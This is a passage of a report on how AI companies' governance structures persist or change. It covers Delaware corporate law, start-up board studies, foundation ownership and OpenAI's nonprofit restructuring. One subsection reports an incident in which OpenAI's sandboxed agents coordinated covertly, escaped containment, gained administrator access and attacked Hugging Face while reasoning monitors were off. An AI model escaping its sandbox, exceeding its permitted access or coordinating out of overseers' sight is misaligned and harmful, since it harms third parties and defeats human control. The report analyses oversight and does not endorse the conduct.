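**Merger.** A merger agreement can replace a company's whole certificate. Section 251 of Delaware's corporation law requires approval by the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock, but not the separate class vote that section 242 requires for amendments. Delaware courts have long accepted that a merger can make changes that an amendment could make only with a class's consent. Northfield could therefore merge with a shell company and cancel the special share with the approval of four directors and just over 50% of the common votes, instead of 85%. The trust's only protection would be its directors' refusal to approve the merger, unless the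 certificate gave the special share a vote on changes made "by merger or otherwise".

A Delaware company can convert into a company of another state with the approval of its board and stockholders, and the conversion plan can include a new governing document. If the company was incorporated before August 2022, any restrictions on mergers in its certificate automatically apply to conversions too. For companies incorporated later, they apply only if the certificate expressly mentions conversions.

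Moving a company's incorporation to another state also changes which shareholders can sue and for what. Nevada normally makes directors pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the stock, before suing on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be $30 billion. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Delaware's courts do little to stop companies from leaving, and in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) the state's supreme court applied its most lenient standard of review to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada.

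**New shares.** Existing shareholders can't insist on buying new stock in proportion to their holdings unless the certificate gives them that right, so a board can dilute them. This is a slow way to defeat a large holder. To reduce the stake of Northfield's founder from 40% to 15%, the company would have to issue about 167 new shares for every 100 it has now, and every other holder would have to support the override. Dilution is much quicker if the certificate already lets the board create stock with whatever voting rights it chooses. A court can still block a share issue whose main purpose is to defeat a shareholder vote.

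A company that runs out of authorised shares must amend its certificate to create more. Listed companies can often do this if more votes are cast for the change than against it. A 2026 change to Delaware law clarifies how this easier test applies when a certificate has its own voting rule for share increases (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

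**Moving assets or staff.** Shareholders must approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but smaller sales, licences and transfers to a wholly owned subsidiary usually need only the approval of the board or an officer. An AI company's most valuable property is unusually easy to move. Officers could license model weights to an affiliate, which would then hire the researchers, while the original company kept its name and its trust. If the chief executive owned part of the affiliate, shareholders could sue for disloyalty, but they would have to discover the arrangement first, and Delaware has recently made some of those suits harder to win.

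### SB 21 and the power to change the rules

A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation cannot stop the state from changing the law that governs it. Section 394 of the state's corporation statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter*, allows the legislature to amend the statute "at the pleasure of the General Assembly" and makes each applicable amendment part of every company's certificate. The state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house to pass such an amendment, but this has not been much of an obstacle.

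In March 2025 the Delaware legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), by 20–0 in the Senate and 32–7 in the House. The bill covers deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, such as a founder who sells the company another business they own. Under a 2024 court decision, the founder needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders to get lenient review in court. SB 21 made either approval enough to protect the founder, except in deals that take a company private. Without either, the founder has to show that the deal was fair.

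The bill also defined "controlling shareholder." Someone with at least a third of the votes can qualify if they also have managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority holder's. Anyone entitled to choose a majority of the board also qualifies, so Northfield's trust is a controlling shareholder even though it has no money in the company.

Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state in the subsequent litigation, links the bill to concern that companies would leave Delaware and take their franchise taxes with them. This is close to the rule-driven path dependence that Bebchuk and Roe describe, in which the people who control companies influence the law that constrains them. The threat of moving a company gives these people influence even if the company stays.

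Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the bill. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority owner for an asset connected with an Idaho wind project, in a $117 million deal that closed without a vote of the other shareholders. The deal predated SB 21, but the bill applied to past transactions unless someone had sued by 17 February 2025. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld both the new protections and their retroactive application. It reasoned that Rutledge could still sue and that he probably had no vested right to the old standard of review.

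An investor who buys shares in an AI company because Delaware courts are strict with controlling founders may find the courts more lenient by the time a dispute arises. Terms in the certificate are better protected, because under SB 21 shareholders can still ask a court to stop an act that violates the certificate or bylaws. A founder who needs the trust's consent under the certificate therefore cannot replace it with the approval of two friendly directors.

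## How often companies change the structures they start with

How often companies change their original structures depends on which part is involved. Founders commonly lose control of the board within a few funding rounds, while rules in place when a company goes public can last for decades. The evidence comes mostly from start-ups, listed corporations and foundation-owned businesses outside AI.

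### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

In 1994 the sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan began following young technology firms in Silicon Valley, partly to see whether founders' ideas left the lasting imprint that Stinchcombe had described. For their Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, they chose firms that were at most about ten years old and had at least ten employees. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model they had started with, and asked the current chief executive what it was now. The researchers sorted the answers by how the firm meant to keep its employees, choose them and control their work. A founder with a "commitment" model, for example, wanted employees to feel they belonged to a family, hired people who fitted the culture, and relied on colleagues to keep one another in line.

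These models concern employment, not voting rights, so they are evidence about a company's informal structure. Informal structure matters at an AI company whose first researchers joined because they believed in its mission.

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reports that 75 of 156 firms had departed from their founder's model in at least one respect by the time they were interviewed, when the typical firm was about six years old. Firms that had hired a chief executive from outside were much more likely to have changed the model (42 of 60, compared with 33 of the other 96).

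Hannan and his co-authors then tracked the firms until June 2001 and counted 28 failures among the 154 for which they had full information. They estimated how each kind of change affected the hazard of failure, which is the chance that a surviving firm fails in a given month. They adjusted the estimates for differences in industry, revenue, venture funding and market conditions.

| | Founder's model kept | Founder's model changed |
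|---|---|---|
| No outside chief executive | 63 firms; the baseline | 33 firms; about 3.3 times the baseline hazard |
| Outside chief executive | 18 firms; no clear difference from the baseline | 42 firms; about 3.1 times the baseline hazard |

Replacing the founder with an outsider did little harm by itself, while changing the employment model, meaning the terms on which people worked, roughly tripled the risk of failure. Changing the model made no clear difference to a firm's chance of listing. But among the 42 firms that listed after the interviews, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at those that had changed only the model. Over three years, that would leave a firm worth about a sixth as much as an otherwise identical one. This is a surprisingly large effect to attribute to a new employment model, and these firms probably had other problems too.

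Some of the damage may come from staff leaving. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) examined turnover at 101 of the firms and found that more people left where the model had changed more, especially long-serving employees. But the researchers could not date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving.

The 2006 study avoids that problem by counting only failures that came after the interviews. But a shortage of money could still have caused both the change and the failure. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that some firms had moved to tighter control of employees under pressure from investors, particularly when cash was short.

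The project provides less evidence about which models last longest. In its early results, from 100 firms, the commitment model was among the less stable. Baron and colleagues later found it among the most persistent, but only twelve firms in their main sample had started with it, and seven of those had kept it.

This evidence suggests that about half of young firms drop some part of their founder's model within several years, and that many of them do worse as a result. Employees have no vote on a company's structure, but they can harm the company by leaving over a change, especially if rivals want to hire them.

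### Board control before listing

Control of the board changes in a more regular pattern. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) reconstructed the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017, using a commercial database and the notices that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they raise private money. Broadly, they treated a board as controlled by executives or investors if one of those groups had most of the seats, and as shared if neither did.

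At the first funding round, the median board has two executives and one investor. At the second, it typically gains another investor and an independent director, who has the deciding vote when executives and investors disagree. Executives control 48% of boards at the first round and investors control 20%. Investors tend to gain a majority in later rounds, and by the fourth they control 62% of boards.

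Control of the board shifts at funding rounds because investors nearly always negotiate the right to elect directors when they buy new shares. Most of these start-ups raised money about every 1.6 years, so they renegotiated control of the board about that often.

Start-ups rarely decide in advance how control of their boards will change. Ewens and Malenko cite research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg in which only one of 213 venture contracts made control of the board depend on the company's financial performance. Anthropic's original plan was therefore unusual in promising its trust more board seats in stages.

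Founders' shrinking stakes explain only part of the pattern, since executives still lose control in later rounds when the founders' stake is held constant. Bargaining power also matters. Investors controlled the board after the second round at 60% of companies that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25% of those that started in 2013, when venture capital was more plentiful. Investor control also fell in industries where Amazon's cloud computing service, introduced in 2006, had made companies cheaper to start.

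These two findings have opposite implications for frontier AI. Developers need far more capital than an internet start-up did in 2010, which gives investors more bargaining power. But investors competing for a place in a funding round have to accept more of the founders' terms, and investors have often competed to fund the leading AI companies.

The sample omits most venture-backed companies that might have qualified, because they never filed the notices, and it under-represents Californian companies. Ewens and Malenko also count every executive director as an entrepreneur, so a board with two hired managers looks the same as one with two founders.

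Founders often lose the top job. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. After three years, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter still held the job when their company went public. Success could hasten the change, because founders who finished the product and raised a large round had also given investors the power to replace them. Investors had more power over founders in those years than they had a decade later, so founders today might be replaced less often.

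### Certificates after listing

A stock market listing ends this regular renegotiation, because a listed company can raise money by selling more shares of an existing class without offering the buyers board seats. In *Fact and fiction in corporate law and governance*, Klausner distinguishes the terms a company adopts for its listing from the changes it makes later, at what he calls the "midstream" stage. Directors rarely propose midstream changes that weaken their own position, and shareholders rarely approve changes that strengthen it, so the terms in force at listing tend to stay.

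Managers therefore have a reason to protect themselves before their company lists. *Bucking the Trend* points out that they can raise money in the offering and still be safe from market discipline afterwards, when their own stakes usually decline. Buyers should pay less for shares in a company with these protections, but the managers still gain if their private benefits of control are worth more to them than the fall in price. The same calculation leads a controller to block a worthwhile reform.

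Even when shareholders press for a change, directors can set the terms because they control the proposals. Some shareholders of Raytheon, the defence company, wanted holders of 10% of the stock to be able to call a special meeting. In 2010 the company proposed an amendment with a 25% threshold and left a rival 10% proposal off the ballot because the two conflicted. Shareholders approved the amendment, since the only alternative was to have no such right.

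### The campaign against classified boards

The classified board, whose members come up for election one group at a time, is the main exception to this persistence. Figures in Governance Intelligence's *S&P 500 moving towards declassification, annual board elections* imply that the number of classified boards among the large American companies in the S&P 500 fell from 303 in 1999 to 126 in 2012. Lucian Bebchuk, who had earlier written with Roe on why controllers block reform, then led a campaign against those that remained. He directed the Shareholder Rights Project, a Harvard Law School clinic that worked for eight institutional investors, mostly public pension funds, with more than $400 billion between them.

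*Towards the Declassification of S&P 500 Boards* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2013) describes the first full year of a campaign by investors to have companies put all their directors up for election every year. The investors sent proposals to 89 companies, and 48 agreed to make the change. Another 40 proposals went to a vote, and 38 of them won a majority, though the votes were only advisory.

In 2012, 42 companies declassified their boards, a third of the companies in the index that still had classified boards. Only three did so after an advisory vote that year, and those three could make the change in their bylaws. At the other 39, management had put its own proposal to shareholders after an agreement with the investors. The campaign worked mainly by persuading directors to use their power to propose amendments.

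A supermajority clause could block a change even when the board supported it. At six companies, management proposed the change and most shareholders supported it, but it failed because the company's rules required 80% approval. If such a rule counts every outstanding share, and the holders of 15% do not vote, the proposal needs 94% of the votes cast. Few contested questions get that much support, and the campaign's successful proposals averaged 82%.

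Bebchuk and colleagues counted 81 companies that had declassified their boards by the end of 2013. The Lipton Archive's *The Classified Board Duels* (2017) counts 102, out of 129 companies that received proposals to do so between 2011 and 2014. By 2022, only about 12% of S&P 500 companies had a classified board.

Bebchuk and his co-authors were assessing their own campaign. Classified boards had been disappearing for a decade before it began, so some of these companies would probably have changed anyway. People also disagree about whether the change did any good. The Lipton Archive describes classified boards as protection against activist hedge funds and short-term thinking. Some studies concluded that removing them had destroyed a great deal of company value, but *Board declassification and firm value* (Catan and Klausner, 2017) disputes this.

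The campaign is strong evidence that a protection that a company has had since it listed can disappear quickly. It succeeded at companies with dispersed owners, where nobody had enough votes to defeat the proposals and directors who ignored a large majority risked losing their seats. At Meta or SpaceX, the same investors could win the support of nearly every shareholder except the founder and still lose, because the founder has most of the votes.

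Other takeover defences have lasted longer. In *The Lifecycle Effects of Firm Takeover Defenses*, Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2022) found that recently listed companies with more defences tended to be worth more than those with fewer, but that the relationship reversed among companies that had been listed longer. A defence may help a young company by assuring a large customer that no buyer will soon take over and abandon the company's commitments. This assurance matters less once the company is established, but companies rarely remove a defence unless it has become very costly and is easy to remove. The findings on value are correlations, and market value doesn't measure benefits or harms to people who own no shares.

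### Foundations as owners

Denmark has an unusually large number of companies with something like a nonprofit parent. Foundations control several of its biggest businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These industrial foundations have no owners, and they need a public authority's consent to change their charters.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. Foundation ownership was more stable than other kinds of ownership, and the foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer, and replaced their managers less often. An owner that cannot pay out the proceeds of a sale to its own directors has little reason to sell, but an owner that seldom replaces managers may also be slow to remove one who misuses a company's AI.

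Part of this stability may come from the founders rather than from foundation ownership itself. Someone who gives a company to a foundation probably already wants it to stay independent, and the business is probably sound enough to stay that way. Also, a foundation that sells its company stops being an industrial foundation, so a study of only today's industrial foundations will miss those that sold.

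Sometimes the people who run such an owner do want to sell. Milton Hershey founded his chocolate company in 1894 and later gave his stock to a trust that supported a school for orphans in Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust had about 31% of the shares in Hershey Foods and 77% of the votes. Its trustees, who had more than half of the trust's money in the company, decided to look for a buyer.

Employees, residents and former pupils objected to the sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop it, and in September 2002 the court issued a preliminary injunction. The trustees turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the plan. The state legislature then made it harder for the trust to give up control.

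This was outside enforcement against the people entitled to decide, and it worked within weeks. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) uses share price movements to estimate that the intervention cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion in lost gains. The trust was the largest shareholder, so the pupils bore part of that loss, although the intervention chiefly protected the town. Fisher was running for governor at the time, and the sale was unpopular with local voters.

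An attorney general who opposed the sale of a nonprofit's control over an AI company could use powers similar to those used in the Hershey case, but might have less political reason to use them. Hershey's trustees were also planning a public sale, which newspapers reported and investors factored into the share price. An attorney general would get no such warning if a chief executive secretly used an unreleased model against a regulator.

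### Founding or listing

The evidence suggests that most features of a company's governance structure become fixed when it lists. The split of seats on a start-up's first board poorly predicts who will control the company three funding rounds later, and the founder may have left by then. But after listing, a company has no regular occasion to renegotiate its takeover defences, voting thresholds or share classes. The features that last longest are those that benefit a person or group who can veto changes to them. Classified boards lacked this protection at most large companies, because shareholders could vote out the directors who benefited from them.

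Ownership by a foundation or trust becomes hard to reverse when the founder hands over control, which need not happen when the company is founded or when it lists. Milton Hershey transferred his stock to a trust in 1918, 24 years after founding the company and nine years before it listed. Once the transfer is complete, the founder's heirs cannot simply take the shares back, and a public official may stop the trustees from selling them.

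For an AI company, its last years as a private company may therefore matter more than its first, as they did when Anthropic's founders took their controlling share. Early choices still affect the outcome, because they determine who has a veto when the company prepares to go public. For example, a founder who lost control of the board in an early funding round would lack the leverage to ask for a special share later.

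Survivorship bias makes all these structures look more durable than they are. Suppose 100 start-ups adopt a rigid mission structure. Sixty fail because investors will not fund them on those terms, and the other forty go public with the structure intact. A researcher who studies only public companies would find that every one had kept its structure, although most of the companies that adopted it had failed. The Stanford project has a milder version of this problem, since it left out firms that failed before they had ten employees.

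Selection also makes it hard to tell how much the voting rules help founders keep control. Founders with a strong bargaining position are more likely to get extra votes at the start and to resist later demands to give them up. They might have kept control almost as long under weaker rules, so their lasting control is partly evidence of their bargaining position rather than of the rules' effect.

There are too few frontier AI companies to show directly how often they change their structures. If each of five companies had a 45% chance of abandoning its structure within ten years, all five would still keep theirs about one time in twenty. Frontier AI companies are also not independent cases, because they share investors and lawyers and copy one another's arrangements. Studies of ordinary companies are a reasonable guide to what will happen to an AI company's board seats and share classes, which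 resemble those of thousands of other firms. They are a much weaker guide to what will happen to a trust that elects most of a listed company's board, because very few companies have ever had one.

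## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders have restructured the business under its nonprofit twice, in 2019 and 2025, and the second restructuring began as a plan to end the nonprofit's control. Only some features of the earlier structure survived, and which ones did depended less on how firmly OpenAI had promised them than on who could insist on them.

### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others incorporated OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). For nine years this made little visible difference to how OpenAI ran.

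The OpenAI Charter of 2018 states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also contains what people now call the stop-and-assist commitment. If a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The commitment was only a published promise, and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation did not contain it.

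When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, its leaders capped what investors could earn from it. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary directly, and OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept AGI off the market. These details come from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign, run largely by lawyers, that opposed the later restructuring.

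### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, a year after the nonprofit's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. Press reports put its stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

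Almost no one who had to approve the plan had a reason to refuse. The nonprofit's directors had proposed it, and investors could expect higher returns from a company that no charity controlled. The obstacle was the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review on 9 October 2024, when the first news of a conversion appeared, and later hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

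In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have a motive to claim credit, and OpenAI was also facing a public campaign and a lawsuit from Musk. But the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has acknowledged that the attorneys general helped strengthen its governance. They negotiated for another five months before saying, in October 2025, that they would not object to the revised plan.

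Because the founders set up OpenAI as a charity in 2015, two attorneys general had a say in 2025, though the legal form did not determine how they would use it. They would have had no charity to protect if the founders had set up an ordinary company with the same mission. Milton Hershey's trust gave Pennsylvania's attorney general a similar say.

### What survived and what was lost

| Feature | Introduced | After October 2025 |
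|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | 2015 | Kept, but mostly limited to choosing directors and overseeing safety |
| Charitable mission | 2015, reworded since | Kept, and written into the for-profit company's certificate |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | 2018 | Kept as a published principle, outside the certificate |
| Profit caps | 2019 | Abolished |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | By 2019 | Abolished |
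| Mission ahead of profit in all the subsidiary's decisions | 2019 | Kept for safety and security decisions only |
| Safety and Security Committee | 2024 | Kept, with a contractual right of approval |

The mission statement on OpenAI's annual tax form has changed more than its legal purpose, which is set out in its certificate of incorporation. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the statement six times in nine filings and that the latest version omits safety, which critics often describe as removing safety from the mission. However, OpenAI agreed with California that the restructuring would leave the legal purpose unchanged, and Delaware's summary of that purpose still refers to the safe development of AGI.

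The nonprofit gave up the profit caps in exchange for a larger shareholding. It had owned about 2% of the old subsidiary and was entitled to all profit above the caps. In the restructuring, it received 26% of the new company. Whether it gains from the exchange depends on how much profit OpenAI eventually distributes. Suppose, hypothetically, that under the old arrangement the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion and everything after that. If OpenAI distributes $800 billion, the nonprofit gets $208 billion under the new arrangement, compared with $16 billion under the old one. If OpenAI distributes $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of about $4 trillion. On these assumptions, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once distributions exceed about $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the scenario the caps were meant for,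 in which AGI makes OpenAI's owners enormously rich.

OpenAI has not published enough about the caps for outsiders to do this calculation with real numbers. Advisers to the attorneys general did see confidential documents, and the agreement with California treats the deal as financially fair to the nonprofit, based on information that OpenAI supplied.

Nobody received an equivalent of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. *Not For Private Gain* conceded that such a right would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing and called the loss of the right "poignant". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

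In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their structure. The removal of the caps and the AGI reservation supports her argument, since both would have cost investors money. But investors would also have gained from the end of nonprofit control, and the attorneys general did not let OpenAI buy out that control, although they accepted shares in exchange for the nonprofit's claim on profits.

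### The Foundation's powers today

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion.

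The Foundation's stake has probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and if all of that bought new shares, the Foundation now has about 22%. A drawback of the warrant is that it rewards the Foundation for fast growth, while the Foundation's directors may have to slow the company down.

**Class N shares.** The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through Class N stock, which only it holds. Under a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps these shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, to change its governance guidelines or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. It also needs approval for any change to its certificate or bylaws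 that would particularly harm the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". Without that wording, the imaginary company Northfield could have used a merger to cancel its trust's special share.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can help remove them by a two-thirds shareholder vote. They may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and everyone votes, outvoting a Foundation with 26% would take holders of 90% of the remaining shares, or about 86% if the Foundation had 22%. The board has nine members, so hostile shareholders could remove three a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Shareholders could use this power to put pressure on a director who seems too cautious, but it would be a slow way to take over the board.

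In safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation replaces a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests with a duty to consider only the mission. Directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests, so when they vote on whether to release a risky model, they may not treat the billions a delay could cost as a reason to release it.

The rule's effect depends heavily on which decisions it covers, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. It clearly covers refusing to release a model that can write cyberattacks. Starting a very large training run or cutting the monitoring budget could be classified as a commercial decision, to which the weaker balancing duty applies. The company's own officers initially decide how to classify each decision.

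The Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over models than any other part of the structure. The board created it in May 2024, more than eight years after OpenAI was founded, to make recommendations on safety. Its first four members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to supervise his own decisions. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the board gave the committee broader authority that September.

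Zico Kolter now chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general required that the committee belong to the Foundation and that its chair stay off the company's board but get the same information as the board's members. The committee can order precautions and can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee, in effect, the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the board resolution defining the committee's authority is public.

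Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. In Foundation meetings they owe a duty only to the charity, but in company meetings they also owe one to investors. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties. They also required most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide who qualifies.

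According to Not For Private Gain (2026), six of the ten directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics of the company. Such interests can be private benefits of control.

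Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction of the Class N rights. It must also pay for experts to help the attorney general review the proposal, but the attorney general would still have to go to court to block it. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot escape it by waiting, though a friendlier attorney general could release the company from it.

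### How oversight has worked

Most of what outsiders know about the committee comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. This is good evidence that the committee has some real influence. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what they cost, because a week's delay to finish a test is much easier to win than the cancellation of a product.

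Events that summer tested the committee on something other than a release. OpenAI was training and evaluating unreleased models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet. Not For Private Gain reconstructs what followed from OpenAI's reports, outside investigators and the press:

- From 12 May, AI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed but did not understand what it meant.
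- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and restarted the evaluations three days later.
- The agents then got out again, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They ran programs on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
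- Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own models were responsible, and announced it on 21 July.

The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which check models' written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations.

The attack bears on whether the Foundation could detect insider misuse, although no executive or engineer ordered it. The committee's remit covers model development, but its best-known power is to stop a release, and nobody had proposed to release these models. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. The committee's members are part-time and depend on the company for information, and the company itself did not know for about a week what its models had done. An executive who secretly used an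 unreleased model would probably be harder to catch, since they could also have the monitors turned off.

In its September review, Not For Private Gain credited the Foundation with keeping its formal powers and using some of them, but found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor had described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. That division of labour is natural for research, but if it also means that the company checks its own work, it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI promised the attorneys general.

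OpenAI says it has responded seriously. It published technical and independent reports, paused some work on its next model, tightened its safeguards and said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. No oversight staff are visible, but some may exist, because the agreement under which the company lends people and resources to the Foundation is also confidential.

The review also noted that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, which it had to do by late October. On 9 September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and safety committee. This clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already serving in 2025, but even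 the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment was enough, though it criticises OpenAI for doing the minimum. Two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the rest, but as a committee member Christiano may have more influence than his single vote suggests, because he has the expertise to recognise a misleading answer.

### California goes to court

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

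In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave him little beyond public material in response to his subpoenas. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

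The suit rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could use against any developer, whether or not a charity controls it. If his account is right, the regular meetings that OpenAI promised in 2025 did not give him what he needed, and he had to use powers unrelated to OpenAI's founding as a charity. Others who want to change OpenAI's structure still appeal to him. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him, in a letter described by the Economic Security Project, to get an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets before a listing and to examine whether its governance is independent enough.

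### Musk's lawsuit

In 2024 Musk, one of OpenAI's main early donors, sued Altman, OpenAI and others in federal court in California to enforce the founding promises. He alleged that they had taken his money for a charity and then turned it into a business for private gain.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. Neither decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, or whether the promise was legally enforceable. Those questions will stay open unless an appeals court disagrees about the timing.

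The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a founding promise through a private lawsuit. The time limit for suing generally starts when a person knows, or ought to know, of the wrong. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, beginning with a subsidiary it announced in 2019. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, because the charity is still in control and the profit caps are in place, but one who waits until the change is unmistakable may be too late. The pension fund that challenged the Moelis founder's agreement lost for a similar reason.

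Such limits are defensible, since investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI after 2019 on the understanding that its structure was lawful. But the limits make private enforcement more effective against sudden breaches than gradual ones. Few of the donors whom the law allows to sue could also pay for two years of litigation against OpenAI. Musk could, but he owned a competitor, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to question his motives.

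The attorneys general were in a better position because they could object to each new transaction. Musk's suit did help them and everyone else in one respect, by forcing OpenAI's directors to answer questions under oath. Without it, the public would not know that the committee had ever delayed a model.

### The Class N shares after a listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. It told reporters that it had not settled the timing and that some of its plans would be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

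Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Under the California Department of Justice agreement, the Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and only its board can decide to give them up. Companies usually adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they go public, but one that weakened the Class N rights would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the rights will continue.

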